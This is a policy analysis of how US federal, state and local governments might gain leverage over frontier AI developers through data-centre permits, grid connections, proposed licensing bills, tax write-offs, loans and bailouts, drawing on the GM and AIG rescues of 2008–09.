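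When a data centre is delayed, other investors sometimes bear part of the loss. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and it starts paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Depending on the contracts, the other owners could bear much of the cost of a delay before the rent starts.

The $3.1 billion also excludes the cost of capital. At 8% a year, tying up $50 billion for six months costs another $2 billion, which brings the worst case to about $5 billion. Officials who could credibly threaten such a delay could get the company to accept terms costing up to that much, such as paying for new transmission lines, but not the $50 billion approval regime in the earlier example. Even if they held up an entire $200 billion programme for six months, the company would lose about $21 billion. It might lose far more if it fell behind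 its competitors, but a general shortage of electricity would delay them too.

A larger company isn't necessarily easier to threaten. If a company grows tenfold, it loses ten times as much when officials delay all its sites, but what it loses by accepting a rule on releases also grows with its size. The threat becomes stronger only if investment grows faster than the company's value, or if electricity becomes harder to find elsewhere. Electricity does seem to be getting harder to find. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4% of the country's electricity, and Chen cites a projection of 426 by 2030. The claim that dependence is growing is therefore plausible for electricity, though it doesn't follow from the size of the investment alone.

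### Who decides whether a data centre can open

A large data centre needs several approvals, and federal officials control few of them.

| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land | City or county; a federal agency if it owns the site | Zoning, building permits, leases |
| Environmental permits | Mostly state or local regulators; the Army Corps of Engineers for many wetlands | Air pollution, water use, building on wetlands |
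| Grid connection | Local utility and regional grid operator, under state and federal regulators | When the site connects and who pays for new lines |
| Power supply | State utility commission; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for most reactors | Electricity rates, new power plants |

Some counties allow data centres "by right", so a project that meets the published standards doesn't need a vote by elected officials. Elsewhere, a council can refuse the project. Federal environmental review is less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires a study of environmental effects only when a federal agency is significantly involved in the project, for example by leasing land to it. A data centre on private land usually needs air permits for its generators, which state or local regulators grant under the federal Clean Air Act.

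Since 1935, federal law has divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states oversee sales to customers and the building of most power plants. Connecting a very large customer to the grid falls near the boundary between federal and state authority. FERC has little authority over the grid that serves most of Texas.

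These decisions also come at different times. A county usually rules on zoning before the company has bought much equipment, so if the county refuses, the company loses some planning work and perhaps a deposit on the land. The utility switches on the electricity at the end, when billions of dollars of servers may be waiting. The utility could therefore hurt the company most, but it earns its money by selling electricity and has no interest in which models the company releases.

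### How Washington has used its powers

Since 2025 the federal government has mostly used its powers to get data centres built faster. President Trump's order of July 2025 covers projects with at least $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand. Agencies must find or create exclusions that let such projects skip full environmental review. As Chen describes, separate orders on coal and nuclear power encourage similar exclusions, and people living nearby will have fewer chances to object.

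The Energy Department has also chosen four of its own sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These would be commercial developments, unlike the supercomputers that the department shares with Nvidia and AMD. The department can authorise privately funded reactors on its land. Its main terms were that companies pay for construction and arrange their own grid connections.

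When the government leases land to AI developers, it can also set terms about their models. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land required companies to plan how to protect the models they kept there, and to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess those models' security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July, apparently before any company had signed a lease. Biden's order is the clearest American example of using land to obtain terms about AI itself, but it didn't last long enough to show whether developers would agree to them. A developer that disliked the terms could also have used private land, so the government's leverage was limited to the time a federal site would have saved.

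In March 2026 the largest companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The pledge was a response to public anger over household electricity bills, and it too placed no conditions on how companies develop or release models.

FERC has been the main forum for the dispute over grid connections. In October 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, asked it to take charge of connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to interstate transmission lines. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the administration wanted, although the Department of Energy (2026) publicly applauded the decision. In *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection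 decision*, Howland (2026) quotes Commissioner David LaCerte as warning, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", that FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed to find them.

The orders did not settle how far FERC's authority extends. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states including Virginia, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

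The grid operators filed new proposals in November. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on users that can reduce their demand, users that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer rules on costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The engineer Shalin Savalia expects customers who can cut their consumption when power is short to get connected sooner (Savalia, 2026, *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*). A company might readily accept that condition, since pausing some computing for a few hours is cheaper than waiting a year for all of it. These terms could change when and where a developer computes, but not which models it trains or releases.

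### Whether officials could ask for more

Most of the bodies that control electricity would have trouble lawfully offering a developer a smoother grid connection in exchange for letting the government test its next model. The Federal Power Act requires the terms that FERC approves to be reasonable and forbids undue discrimination between customers. FERC could hardly put one company at the back of the queue because of a dispute about AI safety.

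Land-use law supports the same conclusion. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that officials who demand land in return for a building permit must show that the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. It later extended the rule to demands for money. These cases don't settle whether officials could demand access to an unreleased model, which is neither land nor money. But a court that applied the same test would probably question how a model's behaviour relates to a building project's effects on traffic, noise or wetlands.

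An informal threat might still work if a company feared suing would take longer than complying. But the threat would be hard to keep secret if the company had good lawyers, and Anthropic has persuaded one court that officials punished it unlawfully for criticising the government. The federal government has more freedom as a landlord, because it can write conditions into a lease and companies can decide whether they want the land.

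### Refusals by states and local governments

While the federal government was speeding up construction, many local governments were trying to stop it. By early October, nearly 500 of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, a little over 1%, had banned data centres or passed a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Eight local governments adopted moratoriums in one week of September, according to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026). In the same week, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban, and Prince William County in Virginia, a state with an unusually high concentration of data centres, moved to end building by right, which lets developers build without case-by-case approval.

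Voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres decided by 4 November 2026, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The article cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia of at least 50 such measures in 13 states during the year. These places put the question on the ballot because people there were already worried, so the result doesn't measure national opinion. But in an NBC exit poll described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

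Local bans have so far had little effect on construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans it counted were delaying 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. At around $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate, the delayed capacity is equivalent to about two sites like the one in the example. The count of over 300 bans probably uses a different date or definition from KGTV's.

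Many bans on data centres delay no projects because nobody had planned to build there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments that impose restrictions before any developer has proposed a project, to give themselves time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, has stopped accepting zoning and building applications for data centres, and in November extended this pause until 30 June 2027. Such bans could matter more later if companies run out of other places with enough power.

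A statewide ban is harder to avoid than a county's. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in 2026. In August, governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). A month later, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) considered where temporary bans might come next, and its list appears to be Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma. In November, Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres.

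None of this directly gives the federal government more influence over developers. A county board can't decide whether a model is safe to release, and federal officials can't order the board to withhold a zoning permit until a developer cooperates. Local opposition could still increase federal influence indirectly by making federal land more valuable, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. Whether it binds a private tenant there is less certain. If more local governments refuse permits, developers might accept terms like those in Biden's order from a future administration in return for using federal land.

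### Generating power on site or building elsewhere

A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own power. xAI did this at its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, where it started running gas turbines in 2024 before it had air permits. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines, and in July 2025 the county health department allowed 15. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which put them under a different regulator.

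xAI avoided waiting for the utility, but it then needed a pollution permit from the county and faced lawsuits and protests. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have orders for years ahead, so a company that starts now may wait as long for a turbine as for a grid connection. A reactor needs federal approval. Memphis has a temporary pause on data centres and has been working on permanent rules, according to Greenwood.

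Developers can often avoid a local ban by building in another county or state. Two thirds of new facilities are planned for rural areas, while local bans are mostly in metropolitan ones, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026). Training a model doesn't require a building near its users, so developers have more choice of location than most businesses. When one state refuses a data centre, another has more reason to accept one and collect the taxes. The states would have to act together to have much influence, but their interests conflict.

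Companies can also build abroad, where they may find cheaper energy or a more welcoming government. But the US requires an export licence to send the chips to many countries, which gives federal officials a say they wouldn't have over a private site in Ohio. The host government also gains a hold over the company. If a developer moved its main computers to a Gulf monarchy to escape American regulators, it would depend on that government for electricity and still need Washington's approval to import replacement chips.

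### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress could give officials direct power over model releases, so they would not have to threaten anyone's electricity. At the start of December 2026, it had three main proposals to do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

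| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Approval needed before every release | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet government standards |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
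| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |

Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, a developer has to wait until the regulator agrees. If a bill only lets officials object, the developer can go ahead unless they find a problem and act in time. An overworked regulator therefore delays models under licensing, but misses dangerous ones when it can only object.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate development most extensively. Evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before the developer sold it. Testing before internal use matters because a developer could use an unreleased model to build the next one. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into building a model, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator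 ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models' actions cause to others.

According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, and most other measures after 18 months.

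Earlier proposals were more generous to the companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Relief from 50 sets of rules is worth a lot to a developer and costs the Treasury nothing, so it could have won the industry's support. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Their sponsors seem to think they can pass a bill without such an override, or at least that public opinion no longer lets them offer one.

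Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill, proposed in July, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That power might stop an accident from getting worse, but it wouldn't give officials a say before a model is released.

None of these proposals was law on 4 December. Schiff had introduced his bill the day before, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Like the Sanders bill, they will all lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The Democrats will then have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills require. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto by President Trump.

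The administration acted without waiting for Congress, issuing an executive order around the beginning of June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

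Companies may agree to such voluntary reviews because they believe in testing, or because the same administration decides on their contracts, export licences and federal sites. If the second reason matters, officials already have considerable informal influence over releases without paying for it. But a developer can refuse a review, and an administration can stop asking for one. A statute would show the public more clearly what officials may demand, and would let a developer challenge those demands in court.

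### A modest budget and scarce staff

A regulator doesn't have to buy a developer's cooperation or, usually, compensate it for lost sales. The regulator's own costs are mainly staff, offices and enough computing to run its tests. They depend on how many models it examines, and hardly at all on how much each cost to train.

The June draft by Trahan and Obernolte authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the independent organisations that verify their work. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest $100 million in a little over an hour. That amount is also about 1.4% of what the federal government spends each year on AI research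 and contracts.

Suppose that five developers each release six models a year, and that testing each model takes ten people four weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 full-time evaluators. If each evaluator costs $1 million a year, including support, they use about a quarter of the $100 million. But if the developers also use three other models internally for every one they release, and those need testing too, CAISI needs about 107 evaluators and spends its whole budget on staff, though Congress could easily afford to give it several times as much.

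Finding 107 suitable people would be harder. They must find abilities that a model's makers might have missed, and most people with that skill can earn far more at a developer than on an ordinary federal salary. The June draft would let CAISI pay technical experts above the civil service scale. CAISI might still lose them to the companies they inspected, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may hesitate to block one of its models.

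The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so a shortage of staff could defeat it. A power to block releases would help, but officials would still need good evidence before using it against a company whose experts insisted that the model was safe.

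FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations for testing. These organisations could recruit at private salaries and spare CAISI some of the work, but developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one, much as banks once looked for favourable credit ratings for their mortgage bonds. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, but the government would still have to hire them.

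Drug regulation suggests that charging companies fees can speed up reviews. By the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration was taking about two years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the decade. Critics have worried ever since that the fees make the agency too eager to please the companies. An AI regulator funded by five developers would face the same suspicion, and it would depend much more on each company's fees. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fees in law and sending them to the regulator regardless of its decisions.

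A power to block models also creates dangers that more staff won't remove. An administration could use it against a developer that had criticised the president and cite safety as the reason. Anthropic could defend itself against the Pentagon partly because it could still sell Claude to everyone else during the lawsuit, but a developer couldn't sell a new model under a blocking order. Opponents would object that blocking American models leaves the market to foreign ones that anyone can download. Supporters could answer that foreign companies must obey the same rules when they sell in the United States, but a regulator can't easily recall a model that people have already copied.

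The data centres would help a regulator enforce its orders. Officials can't see how a developer has changed a model, but a site that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide, and inspectors could check how much computing a training run used. A developer with $50 billion of equipment in Texas also can't quickly leave the country to escape an order. This is the strongest sense in which investment has made developers more dependent on the government, but officials would control releases only if Congress passed a law and the regulator could hire people who understand the models.

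## Loans, tax breaks and rescue when private money runs short

Congress hasn't yet given officials power over model releases, but AI companies' own spending might eventually make them need the government's help. A firm that invests $200 billion a year can run out of cash much faster than one that invests $2 billion. In the earlier example, the firm would accept terms costing up to $30 billion while it had willing investors, and up to $70 billion once some had left. In autumn 2026, a few AI companies moved noticeably in that direction.

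### Cash flow and purchase commitments

A profitable company can still spend more cash on property and equipment than its operations bring in, which is called negative free cash flow. This can happen because the company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

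The combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald, with more than half of the fall in the latest quarter. The companies' own results support the total. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion and Alphabet's fell 73% to $19.7 billion, together accounting for about three quarters of the decline. Microsoft and Meta together still had about $85 billion.

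Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, though Meta's was only minus $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Without a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent building up inventory, partly for the AI chip systems it has begun to sell, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about minus $0.7 billion. Alphabet had no trouble covering the gap. Rijo reports that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, and bought back no stock.

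Alphabet's future commitments are much larger. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which are multi-year contracts for chips, servers, electricity and other things, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). It had also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. The purchase commitments equal a little over five years of its current operating cash flow. That is a heavy burden but not obviously a dangerous one, since some payments are due after 2031 and cash flow may keep growing.

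Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. A backstop covers losses or repays debts if the borrower can't, so if a tenant of one of these data centres stops paying, Alphabet has to pay instead. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, Alphabet put its maximum payments under backstop agreements at $5.7 billion as of the end of 2025. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of promise.

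### Which companies investors stopped trusting

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published these results, erasing $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in its history, according to Chittum. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after its own results, while Microsoft's rose. Tech stocks fell more broadly on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked that fall to voters' rejection of data centres.

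Shares in AI companies that rent out data centres fell much further that day than those of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that partway through trading, Amazon was down 2.5% and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2%. Nvidia was down 9%. CoreWeave, which borrows to build data centres and rents them out, was down 12%, and its smaller competitor Nebius 15%. Both stocks had fallen by at least half since the Nasdaq's record on 6 October. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

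The hyperscalers are short of free cash mostly because they choose to build so quickly. If Alphabet had spent half as much on property and equipment in the third quarter, its free cash flow would have been positive, at about $17 billion. Its purchase commitments would make a sudden cut in spending harder, but it has a profitable advertising business and investors still buy its bonds. Alphabet would very likely refuse emergency government money offered on strict terms.

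OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because they need outside money for their plans. Anthropic's infrastructure commitments are about as large as Alphabet's purchase commitments, but it has no search business to pay for them. If investors withdrew, both developers would have to renegotiate their contracts or shrink. Shrinking would be painful, but a developer that stopped training its largest models could still sell its existing ones. As the earlier example showed, a company will concede much less for public money if it can tolerate a smaller plan.

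Indebted data centre builders like CoreWeave would probably need help first. They must keep paying interest even if construction stops, and higher interest rates had already made it harder for them to raise money before the election. But rescuing them would give the government little control over AI, because CoreWeave decides where to build and whom to rent to, while its customers decide which models to train and release. The government could in principle make a rescued builder require safety testing from its tenants, though a developer that objected could rent elsewhere when its lease allowed.

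The November fall also shows that permits can affect a company's access to money. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Investors who fear delays charge more for their capital, so state and local officials can make private finance scarcer by delaying permits. But they can't easily use this effect to bargain with one developer, because the fear of delays affects every company that builds data centres.

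### Writing off equipment at once

The federal government already helps pay for AI equipment through the tax system. Companies normally deduct the cost of a server from their taxable income over six tax years, but the tax law President Trump signed in July 2025 permanently lets them deduct all of it in the first year. The rule covers servers, networking equipment and much other machinery, but not the main structure of a data centre, which companies still deduct over 39 years.

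Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at the federal rate of 21%. The deduction saves it $2.1 billion in tax whether it writes off the servers immediately or over several years, so the immediate write-off only lets it save the money sooner.

| Tax year | Tax saved with immediate write-off | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,100 million | $420 million |
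| 2 | $0 | $672 million |
| 3 | $0 | $403 million |
| 4 | $0 | $242 million |
| 5 | $0 | $242 million |
| 6 | $0 | $121 million |
| Total | $2,100 million | $2,100 million |
| Value in year 1, if money costs 8% a year | $2,100 million | $1,840 million |

The company has an extra $1.68 billion of cash in the first year, which it gives back through higher taxes over the next five years. The lasting benefit is $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the servers. Only about $208 million of this comes from the 2025 law, because under the previous law the company could still have written off a fifth of the cost immediately in 2026.

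If the four largest spenders put $250 billion of equipment into American data centres in a year, the write-off would postpone $42 billion of tax, a delay worth about $6.5 billion to them. That is close to the $7.1 billion a year that the government spends on AI research and contracts. OpenAI's direct gain is much smaller because it makes losses and has no tax bill to reduce. It benefits mainly if the owners of the data centres it rents pass on some of their savings.

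The write-off gives officials no control over any of these companies. A tax break that every firm can claim is worth the same to a company whether or not it accepts the government's terms, so it doesn't affect that choice. Officials also can't threaten to take it away from a particular company, because the write-off is a right under the tax code and federal law bars the president from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

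Congress could change this by attaching conditions. If only companies that submitted their models for testing could write off equipment at once, a developer that bought $50 billion of American servers a year would lose about $1.3 billion a year by refusing. That would cover a great deal of testing, but it is far less than the $50 billion cost of the approval regime in the earlier example. The developer would have more reason to comply when cash was scarce, because refusing would add $8.4 billion to its first-year tax bill.

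Congress has attached conditions to tax breaks before. Under the 2022 climate law, a clean power plant could earn a tax credit of 30% instead of 6% if its builder paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices. A company that claims the CHIPS and Science Act's tax credit for chip factories may have to repay the credit if it substantially expands advanced production in China within ten years. A government worried about AI models would want this second kind of condition, which restricts what a company does beyond the factory that earned the credit.

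A larger credit would give Congress more to bargain with. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the chip factory credit, by then 35%, to AI servers and data centres. On $10 billion of servers, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, over thirteen times the value of the immediate write-off. If Congress agreed, its best chance to set conditions would be before the credit took effect, because companies would fight much harder to keep a benefit once their investors relied on it.

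### Loans for power plants and suppliers

A federal loan can lower a project's cost even when the borrower could get a private loan. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years. In October 2025 the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to the utility American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines, partly to meet demand from data centres.

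If the government's interest rate were two percentage points below a private lender's, Constellation would save about $20 million a year. It had signed its contract with Microsoft and begun work on the restart more than a year before it got the loan, so it probably would have gone ahead anyway. The loan binds Constellation, not Microsoft. Officials could in theory have made Microsoft's cooperation on AI testing a condition of the loan, but Microsoft could have bought power elsewhere, and Constellation could have borrowed from a bank.

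Loans let the government offer much more money than Congress appropriates. Since 1990, federal agencies have generally needed an appropriation only for what they expect a loan to cost the government, not for the full amount. If officials expect to lose 10% of what they lend, $1 billion of appropriations supports $10 billion of loans. Comparing private investment with federal AI spending therefore understates what the government could offer a company that needed credit.

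The July 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans and guarantees from its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to suppliers of important technologies. For 2027 the administration requested another $20 billion for the office's loan programme, according to McDougal. The request was part of a $350 billion reconciliation proposal, which none of the congressional committees' defence bills had addressed by August 2026. The office has mostly financed suppliers, including MP Materials, rather than AI developers.

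A government that lends money keeps some influence for longer than one that pays a grant. A loan agreement can forbid the borrower to sell assets, pay dividends or change owners until it repays the loan, and the government may demand early repayment if the borrower breaks these terms. But a financially healthy company can end these restrictions by borrowing elsewhere to repay the government, so the government's influence would last only while private lenders considered the company too risky.

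### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps the government to finance its data centres. She said a federal "backstop" would reduce the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of what it needed. OpenAI then planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of about $20 billion.

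Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Her point was that industry and government both had to help build industrial capacity. The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

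David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers, and that others would take the place of one that failed. He also said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier to obtain. A government's refusal to rescue a company is more convincing when it has several substitutes.

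Sacks was more worried about the industry as a whole. Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* quotes this remark and Friar's as evidence that a rescue is coming, but omits her correction. The campaigners are right that the two White House positions are hard to reconcile. Officials might easily let one developer fail, but would find it much harder to stand aside if the whole industry stopped investing.

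The government could get substantial concessions from a company like OpenAI by guaranteeing its debt. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, the company would save $4 billion a year, and the government would initially pay nothing. In return, officials could ask for anything that cost OpenAI less than $4 billion a year. If the chance of default were 10% and half the money were recovered, taxpayers' expected loss would be $5 billion, but an actual default would cost them $50 billion.

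OpenAI has also looked for a private guarantor. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee of $250 billion of debt for OpenAI's 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, as well as $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Critics call such deals circular, because Nvidia would be helping a customer buy Nvidia's products. A guarantee from Nvidia would still give OpenAI a better alternative to a federal one. But if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could owe almost a year's profit at its latest rate, possibly just when demand for its chips had collapsed.

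### What rescue money bought at General Motors and AIG

The strongest American evidence that government money can buy control over a large company comes from the financial crisis of 2008. General Motors (GM), then the largest American carmaker, was close to running out of cash that December. The Senate failed to pass a rescue bill, so President Bush lent GM $13.4 billion from a $700 billion fund that Congress had created for financial companies. The loan required GM to produce a plan for becoming viable.

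President Obama's officials rejected GM's plan in March 2009, told its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step aside, and gave the company 60 days to produce a harsher plan. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. The Treasury financed GM through bankruptcy and took 61% of the new company's shares in return for most of the money it had provided. GM dropped four of its eight American brands, closed more than a dozen plants, and cut thousands of jobs and more than a thousand dealers. It also got a new chairman and several new directors.

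The rescue of the insurer AIG was faster and larger. AIG had insured banks against losses on mortgage investments and could not pay what it owed when those investments collapsed. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion at more than 11% interest in return for a 79.9% stake. Officials replaced AIG's chief executive, and the company later sold large parts of its business to repay the government.

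| | General Motors | AIG |
|---|---|---|
| Federal support | $49.5 billion | Up to $182 billion |
| Government's largest stake | 61% | 92% |
| Main changes | New leaders, fewer brands, plants and dealers | New leaders, sale of large subsidiaries |
| Government sold its last shares | December 2013 | December 2012 |
| Result for taxpayers | Loss of about $10.5 billion | Gain of about $22.7 billion |

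No private lender would have lent GM this much in 2009, because the banks were in trouble too. Refusing the government's terms probably meant liquidation for GM, and AIG's board had only hours to decide. Both companies had almost no alternative, so officials could impose almost any terms on managers and shareholders. Intel was in a far stronger position in 2025, which helps explain why the government got much less from it for a similar kind of payment.

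Even after these rescues, officials made limited use of their control. The Obama administration called itself a reluctant shareholder and said it would vote only on major questions, such as the choice of directors, leaving GM's managers to decide which cars to build. The administration wanted a company it could sell again. Congress intervened more, requiring GM to offer arbitration to the dealers it had dropped, and GM then agreed to take hundreds of them back.

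The government's control also ended when it sold its shares. The limits on executive pay ended too, and neither company now needs the Treasury's consent for its decisions. If the government rescued an AI developer to influence model releases, it would therefore need terms that outlasted repayment, such as a golden share like the one at US Steel. A developer in crisis might accept such terms, but later governments would have to enforce them when it no longer needed help.

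An AI developer in trouble might also have more choices than GM did. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia could each buy a struggling developer or lend to it, unless the same crisis had weakened them all. Foreign investors might also offer money, although the president could block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. The government would be in the position it held as GM's lender only if a developer failed while the whole sector was collapsing.

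Officials would need new legal powers to repeat the GM or AIG rescue. In 2010, Congress closed the fund that had paid for GM's rescue and barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending designed to save a single company, such as its lending to AIG. An emergency loan to OpenAI on that scale would probably need an act of Congress. Legislators could use the act to set conditions, but the company might fail before it passed.

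### When the government cannot let a company fail

A government can also refuse a deal and let the company fail. But if officials think that failure would do $100 billion of damage to the public, they would rather pay $30 billion with no conditions. A company that knows this can reject burdensome terms and wait. The side that would be hurt more by a delay usually gets the worse deal, and that may be the government, even though the company is the one that needs money.

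AIG's shareholders and managers lost most of their bargaining power in 2008, but the banks it owed money to kept theirs. In November the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked AIG's largest trading partners to accept less than they were owed. Only UBS was willing, and only if the others agreed. Officials had already shown they would not let AIG default, so the banks had little reason to compromise. They received the full $62 billion face value of their contracts with AIG, partly from collateral AIG had already handed over.

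The government owned nearly 80% of AIG but could not stop it from paying bonuses. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million to staff in the division that had caused its losses, under contracts signed before the rescue. The Treasury secretary asked for changes, but AIG's new chief executive said the company was legally bound to pay and needed these people to wind down its trades. Researchers at a rescued AI developer would have a similar hold over the government, since officials couldn't run the company without them.

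If Sacks is right that other developers would replace a failed one, probably no AI company is yet in AIG's position. A developer's data centres and models would also survive a bankruptcy, and a court could keep its services running while new owners took over, just as GM kept making cars during its bankruptcy. Officials could therefore let shareholders lose everything without losing the technology. A threat to do this would be weaker if government agencies depended on one developer's model for classified work, or if its failure forced companies like Alphabet and Nvidia to honour hundreds of billions of dollars of guarantees.

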